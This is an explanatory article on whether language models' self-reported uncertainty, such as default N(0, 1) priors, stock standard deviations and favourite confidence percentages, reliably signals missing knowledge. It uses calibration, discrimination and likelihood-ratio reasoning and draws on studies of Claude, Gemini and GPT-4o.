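# Language models' self-reported uncertainty as a signal of missing knowledge

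## What would make a stated uncertainty a sign of missing knowledge?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what comes next. They usually answer a factual question whether or not they learned the answer in training. Readers can seldom tell the two cases apart from the wording, because models tend to phrase falsehoods as confidently as correct statements (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*). One remedy is to ask the model for a number that expresses how unsure it is. Statisticians call this elicitation and have long used it with human experts. The expert, or the model, expresses a belief as a number or a whole probability distribution. Stated uncertainty is any such number in a model's answer.

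Ideally, a model's stated uncertainty rises where it lacks knowledge. But it might instead depend on the wording of the question or a habit from training, and a reader can't tell the cause from the number alone. Distinguishing these causes requires a few definitions, mostly from statistics.

### One question in three forms

A user can ask a language model to express its uncertainty about the area of Vänern, the largest lake in Sweden, as a percentage, a range or a distribution. For a percentage, the user asks for a best answer in square kilometres and the chance that it is right, which could mean that the true area is within 5% of it. For a range, the user asks for two limits that contain the true area with 95% probability. For a distribution, the user asks for a mean, which is the model's best guess, and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true area typically lies from that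 guess.

Suppose a model's best guess is 5,600 with a standard deviation of 300. If its belief follows a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so its 95% range should run from 5,012 to 6,188. It should also give about a 65% chance that the true value is within 5% of its guess, because 5% of 5,600 is 280, a little less than one standard deviation. The standard deviation, the range and the percentage are three ways of expressing the same belief, but a given model may not report them consistently.

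A normal distribution is usually written N(mean, variance), where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the answer above is N(5,600, 90,000). Some software puts the standard deviation second instead. In the statistical language Stan, normal(0, 2) has a standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4, as *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (2026) points out. The two conventions agree for N(0, 1), since 1 squared is 1.

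Statistical work mostly uses the mean and standard deviation. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) instruct a model to act as an expert statistician and return a normal prior for each regression coefficient. A prior is a probability distribution that an analyst states for an unknown quantity before using the data at hand. The model's stated scale is the standard deviation it gives for its own estimate. The prompt describes the problem and the features but includes none of the data, so the model's answers must come from the prompt and from training.

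### Why statisticians write N(0, 1)

A regression of this kind predicts an outcome, such as the sale price of a house, as a weighted sum of features such as floor area and age. The weights are the coefficients, and their size depends on the units. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, give the example of predicting votes from age: a prior that suits age in years will not suit age in months, because the coefficient becomes twelve times smaller. Analysts get round this by standardising. The recipe in the user's guide to Stan is to subtract the mean of a variable and divide by its standard deviation:

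$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s_x}$$

If floor area averages 100 square metres with a standard deviation of 30, a house of 130 square metres gets the value 1 and a house of 70 gets −1. If price is standardised in the same way, a coefficient of 0.5 means that a house one standard deviation larger sells for half a standard deviation more, other features being equal.

On this scale, coefficients are small. With a single feature, the least-squares coefficient equals the correlation between feature and outcome, so it lies between −1 and 1. Strongly correlated features can push coefficients outside that range, but the textbook author John Kruschke, quoted in *Metric Predicted Variable with Multiple Metric Predictors*, does not expect them to exceed it by much. N(0, 1) fits this well because it puts 68% of its probability between −1 and 1 and about 95% between −2 and 2. In *Moving beyond noninformative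 priors*, Lemoine (2019) explains that this means a change of one standard deviation in the predictor is unlikely to move the response by more than one standard deviation and will almost never move it by more than two.

The prior is weak enough that a modest amount of data overrides it. With uncorrelated standardised features, $n$ observations and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the formulas that Zou and Liu use make the analyst's final estimate equal to the estimate from the data multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. For 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, the multiplier is 20/21, or about 0.95, so the prior pulls the estimate about 5% of the way towards zero. One extra observation of no effect would pull it about as far.

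N(0, 1) is one of several conventional priors. Gelman and colleagues recommend a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5, which has much heavier tails. rstanarm, a regression package from Stan, defaults to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the standardised scale, according to its documentation. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) orders priors from flat to specific. In a version of that ordering from the Stan developers' advice, reported by the blog Healthcare Economist, normal(0, 1) is "generic weakly informative", one level less specific than a prior tailored to the problem.

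So calling N(0, 1) "uninformative" is loose, because it makes a definite assumption about size that affects the results. In Lemoine's simulations of a comparison between two groups, an N(0, 1) prior cut false positives nearly by half compared with a nearly flat prior, but it also missed more real effects in samples below 50. According to the spsurv paper, tightening its default prior from a standard deviation of 2 to 1 raises the risk of a conflict between prior and data.

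A wider prior isn't necessarily more neutral either. In *Logistic regression models*, Newman, Villa and King (2025) discuss regressions that predict a probability, where very wide priors on the coefficients concentrate belief near 0% and 100%. To keep the probability itself roughly even between 0 and 1, they derive a variance of $\pi^2/(3(p+1))$ for each coefficient, where $p$ is the number of standardised features. This variance is 1.10 with two features and 0.33 with nine, so N(0, 1) is close to neutral with two but too wide with nine. Outside the standardised setting, N(0, 1) can be absurd. As an answer about Vänern's area in square kilometres, it would mean near certainty that the lake covers less than 2 square kilometres.

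Gelman and colleagues describe a default prior as "a starting point or placeholder", to which the user adds real information where there is any. An analyst may therefore write N(0, 1) because they have nothing better or because it is the convention. Both explanations are also possible when a model gives this answer, if its training text contains the convention. A default value is a stock number that a model returns for many different questions, and the unit-variance default is the answer N(0, 1) given in place of an estimate.

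A mean of 0 can reflect either missing knowledge or good knowledge that a feature has no effect. Only the stated standard deviation distinguishes the two, because in the second case the model should give a small one, for instance N(0, 0.01).

### Ignorance and chance

Uncertainty about the area of Lake Vänern concerns a fixed fact that anyone can look up. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as one learns more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world or in sampling, and it remains however much one learns. The standard example is uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin.

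Ahdritz and colleagues show that a language model can give a word a low probability either because it lacks knowledge or because several words would fit. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it wrongly writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gave "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low figure suggests missing knowledge, because only one country is correct. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gave "lakes" 5%, the low figure need not suggest missing knowledge, because the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and other sensible words.

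They also trained a small model on artificial questions with two possible answers. Some questions had a fixed answer, and others got a new random answer each time they appeared. On unseen questions of both kinds, the model started at 50%, which is the correct forecast in either case. When the researchers then put example answers in the prompt, the prediction moved for the questions with fixed answers but not for the random ones. The difference showed only when the available information changed. Removing information and observing whether the stated uncertainty changes relies on the same logic.

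In a regression, the variance of a prediction is the noise variance plus a term for what the analyst does not know about the coefficients. With one standardised feature at the value 1, a noise variance of 1 and an N(0, 1) prior, the total before any data is 1 + 1 = 2. After 20 observations, the term for ignorance has fallen by 95%, to 1/21 (about 0.05), but the total has fallen by less than half, to 1.05. A stated scale for a coefficient should include only the part due to ignorance, while a range for the price of one house should include both. If a model answers a question about the coefficient with the general spread of house prices, its stated uncertainty will hardly depend on how much it knows about the coefficient.

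### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which a model states more uncertainty on the questions where it is more wrong. A model can have either property without the other.

Three hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence for 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% for the other 400, of which 160 are right. Model C divides the questions into the same two groups as Model B but gives 99% confidence for the first group and 95% for the second.

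| Model | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 99% or 95% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help identify the 300 wrong answers. It could have produced these percentages from its overall success rate alone, without any information about individual questions.

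Expected calibration error puts a number on the gap between confidence and accuracy. The analyst sorts the $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the differences with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. A perfect score is zero, which Models A and B both reach. The measure depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bins, and it does not measure discrimination.

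The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. When all answers in a bin carry the same stated probability, the score exactly equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy questions from hard ones, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. For 70% accuracy, the constant is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A has no penalty and no reward, so its score is 0.21. Model B gets a reward of 0.06 for separating easy questions from hard ones. Model C gets the same reward but also a penalty of 0.126 for overstating its probabilities, so its score is 0.276, which is worse than that of Model A, which gave every answer the same probability.

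AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. Models B and C score the same because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and a user who knew how C's percentages relate to B's could rescale them to recover B's.

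For ranges, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. With lower limits $l_i$, upper limits $u_i$ and true values $t_i$, it is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le t_i \le u_i\}$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each range that succeeds and zero for each that fails. Ranges labelled 95% should reach a coverage of 0.95. Zou and Liu apply the same count to coefficients, with the 95% interval that each stated mean and scale imply.

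A model can reach high coverage by giving the same default answer to every question. The 95% interval of N(0, 1) runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and most standardised coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so a model that always returned N(0, 1) would have coverage near 100% without knowing anything about any feature. It would be miscalibrated because its ranges are too wide for a 95% label, though this errs on the side of caution. It would fail completely at discrimination, because its stated uncertainty would be the same whether its error was large or small. An analyst can check discrimination by ranking the questions by stated range or standard deviation and seeing whether the ranking follows the size of the errors.

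### A default value as a diagnostic test

Error is an imperfect measure of missing knowledge. A model can guess correctly, and it can be confidently wrong because its training text was wrong. A default value such as N(0, 1) allows a more direct check, since an answer either contains it or doesn't.

Doctors judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. A test that comes out positive for everyone has perfect sensitivity but is worthless because its specificity is zero. For a default value, sensitivity is the share of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer on which it gives that value, and specificity is the share of questions it has the knowledge to answer on which it does not. The default value signals missing knowledge only if both rates are high.

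The share of defaults that mark missing knowledge depends heavily on specificity, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model lacks the relevant knowledge on 100 of 1,000 questions and returns the default on all 100. If it also returns the default on 60% of the other 900, it gives 640 defaults, and only 16% of them mark missing knowledge. If it does so on 5% of the other 900, it gives 145 defaults, and 69% of them mark missing knowledge. Sensitivity is 100% in both cases. Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with specific-looking numbers gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

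Measuring sensitivity is fairly easy, since an experimenter can remove the knowledge on purpose. In an anonymised control, the experimenter asks the same question without the meaningful names and descriptions. Zou and Liu replace the feature names with labels such as feature_1 and the dataset description with a sentence that has no content. Specificity is harder to measure because a meaningful name does not guarantee that the model knows anything about the feature. A default on a named question therefore counts as a false alarm only if separate evidence shows that the model has the knowledge, for example a correct answer to the same question in another form.

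Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, asked several models for priors to use in medical prediction. For a heart disease dataset, many of the priors from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo were standard normal distributions, N(0, 1). The researchers found this "reassuring" because they took it to mean that the model fell back on an uninformative prior when unsure of its knowledge. GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 returned considerably better priors for the same features, which is consistent with GPT-3.5-turbo having less knowledge but does not establish it. The researchers' interpretation assumes that a default answer indicates missing knowledge, which is the point in question. Zou and Liu provide evidence on sensitivity, since one of their models returned N(0, 1) every time they hid the feature names. Specificity depends on how often a model gives the same answer when the names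 are shown.

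## What do models answer when a question gives them nothing to know?

Zou and Liu hid the feature names as part of a larger audit of whether a language model's priors improve regressions on as few as 20 observations. In the prompt, they told the model that the outcome and all the features were standardised, described each feature in one line, and asked for an "informative Gaussian prior" for every coefficient, with the model's best guess of its sign and magnitude. The model wrote one sentence of reasoning per feature, then listed the priors' means and standard deviations.

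Most of the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model from Google. Each gave three answers to each prompt. The main benchmarks cover California house prices (once with real prices and once with artificial ones), the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, breast tumours, an artificial problem with random coefficients, and 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ends. Claude answered for all of these except the New York sales. Gemini answered for all of them, plus 20 other public datasets and three problems from physics and economics. That makes 28 for Gemini, counting the two California benchmarks as one because they share their features.

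In the anonymised control, the features were named feature_1, feature_2 and so on, and all had the same description, "a standardized real-valued feature". Claude returned N(0, 1) for every coefficient on every draw. Gemini returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems, but its standard deviations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

These results rest on fewer distinct questions than datasets, because without names, two datasets with the same number of features give practically the same prompt. Claude's benchmarks have 6, 8 or 10 features, so it answered only three or four different questions. Its answer is clearly stable when the question is repeated, but the control gives little evidence of how it would change with the wording.

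An analyst also has to define the default separately for each model. If only N(0, 1) counts as the default, its sensitivity to missing knowledge in this control is 100% for Claude and close to zero for Gemini. If any mean near zero counts, sensitivity is about 100% for both, but this wider definition also includes features that the model has learned have no effect.

### Forbidding the zero

A model that gives a mean of zero could still have a different guess if it had to make one. For instance, it might recognise a famous dataset from the number of features. Zou and Liu therefore gave Gemini the anonymised questions again and told it not to default to zero.

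Gemini filled in a fixed pattern that depended on a feature's position in the list. The mean for feature_1 was positive in every draw. For feature_2 it was negative in 94% of draws, for feature_3 positive in 95% and for feature_4 negative in 83%. The means were about 0.20 in size at the top of the list and shrank further down. Their signs matched the true ones 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On 20 of 26 regression problems, the pattern predicted worse than the best prior centred on zero.

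The result still fell short of the threshold Zou and Liu had set in advance, which was 80% of problems. The share of correct signs was between 35% and 65% on only 71% of problems, and the correlation between the forced answers and the answers with names was below 0.3 on only 56%. The shortfall in signs means little, because the most common number of features in these problems is eight, and eight coin tosses give between 35% and 65% heads only 71% of the time.

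The correlations need more explanation, since with eight features about three quarters of them would fall below 0.3 by chance. Zou and Liu point out that the pattern happens to suit datasets whose first column is the main positive influence, such as the California housing data, where the correlation is 0.63. This is plausible because hidden knowledge would only have pushed the correlations up, but the correlation is −0.80 for a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings and −0.92 for one on voting.

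### Random strings and a coin

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to predict the correlation between two columns of a table and to give a standard deviation "as a measure of uncertainty". For 50 pairs of columns, they used random strings such as abc123 as the column names. GPT-4o predicted a correlation of exactly 0 for all 50 pairs and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them.

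They trace the 0.1 to a textbook formula. If two variables are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of $n$ observations still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD}(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For 100 observations, this is 0.1005. When Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o what sample size it was assuming, it answered 100 in all 50 test cases. They conclude that the model was reporting aleatoric uncertainty, the variation from sampling, when they wanted the uncertainty from not knowing what the columns are.

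The inference is reasonable but uncertain. GPT-4o named the sample size only when asked, and 100 is a common default, so the model may have produced two familiar values that happen to agree. The prompt also ruled out a standard deviation of zero, which may have encouraged the model to choose a small round number just above it. Either way, 0.1 is far too small to express ignorance. If every correlation from −1 to 1 seemed equally likely, the standard deviation would be 0.58.

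*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 for a prior on a coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, given the context "I have no information about the coin. Any bias is equally likely." Gemini returned Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 1. But the second sentence of the context practically defines that distribution, so the model only had to translate it into mathematical notation.

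Gemini translated Huang's other contexts in the same way. For a user who was quite confident the coin was fair, it returned Beta(5, 5), with a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.79. For a coin with a strong bias towards heads, it returned Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.9. In each case, the stated uncertainty followed the user's description of their own beliefs. A model with ordinary knowledge of coins would predict a share of heads near a half, so Beta(1, 1) is very unlikely to reflect Gemini's own knowledge. The experiment shows that the model can express "no information" as statisticians do, but it is weak evidence about when the model would do so unprompted.

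### What the defaults imply

When standardised features are uncorrelated, their coefficients are correlations, so the answers about coefficients and correlations are on the same scale and the true values can't exceed 1 in size. The table shows what each answer implies in that case, using 0.4 as a typical standard deviation for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Default | 95% range | Probability on impossible values |
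|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | mean 0, standard deviation about 0.4 | −0.78 to 0.78 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | correlation 0, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.20 to 0.20 | practically 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Beta(1, 1) for a coin | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0 |

None of the three models in the upper rows had any information about the variables, yet their standard deviations differ by a factor of ten. Taken at face value, these would mean that GPT-4o has far more information about a pair of random strings than Claude has about feature_1. The difference is even larger in terms of data, because with a noise variance of 1, a prior with standard deviation $s$ carries as much weight as $1/s^2$ observations. Claude's default therefore counts as one observation, Gemini's as between 4 and 11, and a standard deviation of 0.1 as 100.

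N(0, 1) looks even stranger as a belief about several coefficients at once. If standardised features are uncorrelated, their squared coefficients add up to the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain, so the total can't exceed 1. With eight such features and an N(0, 1) prior on each coefficient, the expected total is 8, and the probability of a total of 1 or less is about 0.2%. With a standard deviation of 0.4, that probability is 38%.

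Correlated features loosen the limit, and in the California benchmark the squared coefficients add up to 2.2. But individual coefficients are still small in practice. Their typical size (the root mean square), calculated from the totals that Zou and Liu report, is 0.53 in that benchmark, 0.27 in the diabetes data and 0.24 in the New York sales. Gemini's range of 0.3 to 0.5 is close to these figures. A statistician who had seen many regressions but knew nothing about a particular feature could defend such an answer as a real belief about coefficients in general. Gemini's anonymised prior also predicted better than N(0, 1) on the New York data. With 20 sales to learn from, its typical error was about 1.07 in standardised units, compared with 1.125 for N(0, 1). Claude's answer makes more sense as a formal placeholder, meant to be overridden by the first data that arrive.

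GPT-4o's default is wrong in the opposite direction, because its range of −0.2 to 0.2 is too narrow. Gong and Castro Fernandez built most of their main benchmark by taking 200 correlations from each of ten equal intervals between −1 and 1, so the default range would contain only about 400 of those 2,000. This is a somewhat harsh standard, because they had dropped correlations that were not statistically significant, and many of those must have been close to zero. Even so, a model that knows nothing about two columns has no grounds for ruling out a correlation of 0.5, which is five standard deviations from the center of the default range.

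Zero is a reasonable guess for the mean only because the prompt fixes the scale and effects can be positive or negative. When an outcome's units are unknown, no default guess is safe. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) asked five language models to predict outcome values on 20 datasets. Given numbers without feature names and a generic label for the outcome, with no solved examples, the models had a median $R^2$ of −13.4. An $R^2$ of 0 corresponds to predicting the average every time, so their squared error was about 14 times as large as it would have been with that strategy.

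### Declining to guess or repeating a convention

Zou and Liu interpret the anonymised answers as showing that the model "declines to guess". The prompt supports this interpretation, because it asks for an informative prior and a best guess of the sign, and neither model gave either one. Both gave non-zero means when the names were visible. Gemini could also invent signs, but it did so only when Zou and Liu forbade it to answer zero.

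GPT-4o's answers fit this interpretation poorly. Its correlation of 0 could be a way of declining to answer, but its standard deviation of 0.1 implies high confidence that the two columns are nearly unrelated.

Alternatively, the models may be repeating what statisticians usually write when they have no information. Capstick and colleagues, for example, use a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), as the "uninformative prior" in their own comparisons. Zou and Liu's prompt also uses N(0, 1) to describe the standardised outcome, so Claude may have picked it up from there.

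A convention can also override a model's knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for two sets of priors on risk factors for heart disease, one "moderately informative" and one "weakly informative". In the moderate set, all three models got the direction of every effect right. In the weak set, ChatGPT and Gemini changed the means to 0, while Claude kept non-zero means. Each model wrote both sets in a single answer, with the same knowledge, so the label "weakly informative" was enough to make ChatGPT and Gemini answer zero.

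In *Had enough of experts?* (2024), the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct always gave its priors as t distributions with 30 degrees of freedom. A t distribution resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails, and textbooks often treat the two as the same from 30 degrees of freedom upward. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters used 5 degrees instead. The priors differed more between models than between tasks, which is hard to explain if they mainly reflect what a model knows about each task.

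The two explanations are compatible, since a model may register that it has no basis for an estimate and then express this in the conventional notation. Users mainly need to know what triggers the default, and the anonymised control can't settle this because its questions all contain the same statistical wording.

To test whether a model's N(0, 1) is just a repeated formula, an experimenter could give the outcome a standard deviation of 50 in the prompt and leave the features standardised. Coefficients could then be 50 times larger, so a model that estimates its uncertainty should widen its standard deviation accordingly, while one that repeats a formula would still write N(0, 1). The experimenter could also offer an explicit option such as "no basis for an estimate" and see whether the model chooses it wherever it previously gave the default. Zou and Liu may already have relevant evidence,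 since they stored the model's one-sentence reasons but did not score them. A reason such as "nothing is known about this feature" would suggest that the model was declining to estimate, although a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the answer.

Researchers who can see a model's internal scores for possible next words, called logits, don't have to rely on the number it writes. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses logits to measure how strongly a model prefers a positive to a negative effect for each feature, across several paraphrases of the question. The average preference becomes the prior mean, and the spread across paraphrases becomes the standard deviation. If a model writes N(0, 1) for a feature but consistently prefers the correct sign, it has knowledge that its written answer leaves out, and the N(0, 1) is probably a convention. If it prefers neither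 sign, or its preference changes with the paraphrase, missing knowledge is the better explanation.

Consistent answers alone would not show that a model knows something, though. When Zou and Liu did not allow zero as an answer, Gemini made feature_1 positive in every draw, despite knowing nothing about it. The logit method could give such a habit a small standard deviation, as if it were firm knowledge. Shuffling the features between paraphrases would guard against this, because an answer based on knowledge would follow the feature's name rather than its position in the list.

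## Do the same default values appear when the question is meaningful?

GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.1 for pairs of random strings is not a useful warning, because the model also gives that value for most pairs of real variables. In their main experiment, Gong and Castro Fernandez asked for a correlation and a standard deviation for 2,096 pairs of real variables, and GPT-4o returned a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of them (74%).

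The names in this benchmark were meaningful. 96 of the pairs came from a collection of known causes and effects, and 2,000 came from public tables on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The researchers used GPT-4o itself to judge whether each Kaggle column name was clear, and they dropped names such as "Unnamed: 0". They also put a description of the dataset in the prompt.

GPT-4o's best guesses of the correlation depended on the content of the question, though its standard deviations mostly did not. When the researchers asked for the correlation alone, the model got the sign right for 78.8% of pairs, and almost always for correlations above 0.7 or below -0.7. They then took 84 pairs with a known causal relationship, all of which the model had given the right sign, and added a fictional context that reversed each relationship. The model reversed its prediction for 80 of the pairs.

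### An assumed sample of 100

Gong and Castro Fernandez explain these answers, like those for random strings, by saying that GPT-4o reports the sampling error for an assumed 100 observations, whatever the columns are. Their example of the uncertainty they wanted instead is the correlation between altitude and precipitation, which might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany. Without information about which country a table covers, a model should give a larger standard deviation than it would with that information, however many rows the table has.

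The account fits the random strings better than the meaningful pairs. The formula 1/√(n−1) holds when the true correlation is zero, which is what GPT-4o predicted for random strings. For a true correlation of ρ, the usual approximation is

$$\text{SD}(r) \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With 100 observations, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.075 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.051 for 0.7 and 0.019 for 0.9. A model that calculated sampling error would therefore state smaller standard deviations for stronger predicted correlations. Rounding to one decimal place could hide this difference only for correlations up to about 0.7.

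Gong and Castro Fernandez also don't specify whether the 50 cases in which GPT-4o named that sample size had meaningful names. Putting the number of rows in the prompt would be a more direct test. If their account is right, the answer should fall to 0.01 for a table with 10,000 rows, but it should stay at 0.1 if that is only a familiar number.

### What a reader can infer from a 0.1

GPT-4o gave 0.1 for 92% of the random pairs and 74% of the meaningful ones. Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an answer of 0.1 points to a meaningless question:

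$$\frac{0.92}{0.74} \approx 1.24$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the model knows nothing about a pair. If we treat random names as cases of ignorance and meaningful names as cases of knowledge, an answer of 0.1 multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.24, which raises the chance to 12%. A ratio of 10 would raise it to 53%.

An answer other than 0.1 is more informative. It came up for 8% of the random pairs and 26% of the meaningful ones, so it would lower the 10% chance that a pair is random to about 3%. But the 8% is only four pairs.

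A meaningful name doesn't prove that GPT-4o knew the correlation, however, so some of the 1,552 answers may have been appropriate. The signs allow a rough correction. If the model knew the sign for a share $k$ of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.788$$

and $k$ is about 58%. Suppose GPT-4o returned 0.1 for the other 42% of pairs as often as it did for random strings. To reach 74% overall, it must also have returned 0.1 for about 61% of the pairs whose sign it knew. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the 10% becomes 14%. Even if the model returned 0.1 for every pair whose sign it didn't know, the figure would reach only 17%.

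This estimate has two limitations. The signs came from a prompt that didn't ask for a standard deviation, and a model can know a correlation's sign without knowing its size. Counting only pairs where the model also knew the size would shrink the group with knowledge and could make 0.1 look somewhat more useful, but only a very large change would make it a good test.

### N(0, 1) and zero means for named features

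The matching false-alarm rate for N(0, 1) is unknown. Zou and Liu report that Claude Opus 4.7 gave this answer for every anonymised coefficient, but they don't report how often it did so for named features. They released the recorded answers with their code, so someone could count these cases.

Default values are probably rare on familiar data. Claude's means for the named diabetes features have a correlation of 0.97 with the slopes from regressing the outcome on each feature separately, and the correlation is 0.96 on the California benchmark. Claude could hardly have achieved such high correlations by answering zero for most features.

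Without names, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's means were at or near zero on all 28 problems. With names, the published results imply that every mean was zero on only one problem, a dataset about a simulated robot arm. Taken at face value, this gives a likelihood ratio of 28, which would raise a 10% probability of missing knowledge to about 76%. Zero for every feature therefore looks like much better evidence of missing knowledge than GPT-4o's 0.1, although the false-alarm rate is based on a single problem.

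A more serious weakness of the comparison is that users can already see that feature_1 has no meaning. A warning would be more useful when the names look meaningful but the model's knowledge doesn't apply. Two of the 28 problems are like this. Both use synthetic data, one labelled as pollen measurements and the other as heart patients' survival, and neither description matches how the data was generated.

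When given plausible names, Gemini no longer defaulted to zero for either dataset, even though it had no relevant knowledge. Its means for the pollen data were further from the true coefficients than its near-zero answers without names, with a total distance of 2.52 compared with 2.10. For the survival data, the distance more than doubled, from 0.55 to 1.28.

A zero for a single named feature is also hard to interpret. Zou and Liu generated three problems from known formulas, for the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed at which particles settle in a fluid and the cost of production. They then added variables that had no effect. Gemini gave all the added variables a mean of exactly zero and gave every variable that mattered the right sign, so its zeros reflected knowledge.

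Gemini's stated scales were also smaller on these problems, averaging 0.14 to 0.17, while most of its scales for anonymised features were between 0.3 and 0.5. This is some evidence that Gemini's stated uncertainty is lower when it has relevant information. But the averages cover all the variables, so they don't show whether the irrelevant ones got small standard deviations.

### Textbook magnitudes

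Even when models give a specific estimate, they use a small set of numbers. Zou and Liu found that 98% of the means in their elicitations were multiples of 0.05, with only 28 distinct values among 306. They call these values "stylized textbook magnitudes".

This rounding does little harm by itself. Rounding a mean to the nearest 0.05 changes it by at most 0.025, while Claude's typical error for a diabetes coefficient was about 0.24. The rounded means also followed the separate slopes closely, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. So a model can return familiar numbers and still convey information, as long as it returns different ones for different questions.

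Older models often failed this condition. *Had enough of experts?* used language models to repeat a study in which six psychologists had described typical small-to-medium effects in their fields. Most of the models centred their answers on a difference of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, and GPT-4 centred its on 0.5. Psychology textbooks conventionally label 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. These answers are reasonable because the question asked about small-to-medium effects, but they did not change noticeably when a model was told to play an expert in a different subfield.

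The same researchers asked for priors on 25 proportions from fields such as healthcare, economics and education. They measured the certainty of each prior by the number of observations it was equivalent to. GPT models were consistently more certain than Llama models, and Mistral-7B-Instruct sometimes returned priors equivalent to more than 1,000 observations. The researchers found no clear difference between fields. These numbers were therefore a better guide to which model had answered than to how well it knew the subject. The fixed degrees of freedom in the Mistral and Llama priors also depended on the model.

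The stock answer can also depend on the request. ChatGPT and Gemini switched to means of zero because Riegler and colleagues had asked for weakly informative priors, though Claude did not switch. Anyone who counts zeros as a sign of ignorance therefore needs to know what kind of prior was requested.

### Favourite percentages

Stated percentages show similar clustering. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty). They used 1,000 questions from MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

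Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The table gives averages over the three tests.

| Model | Favourite answer | Share of answers | Share of top three | Right when giving the favourite | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% | 0.84 |
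| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% | 0.74 |

Every model here was overconfident when it gave its most common confidence value, by 10 to 29 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence in 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. Repeating one value would be harmless if a model were right about equally often on most questions and the value matched that rate.

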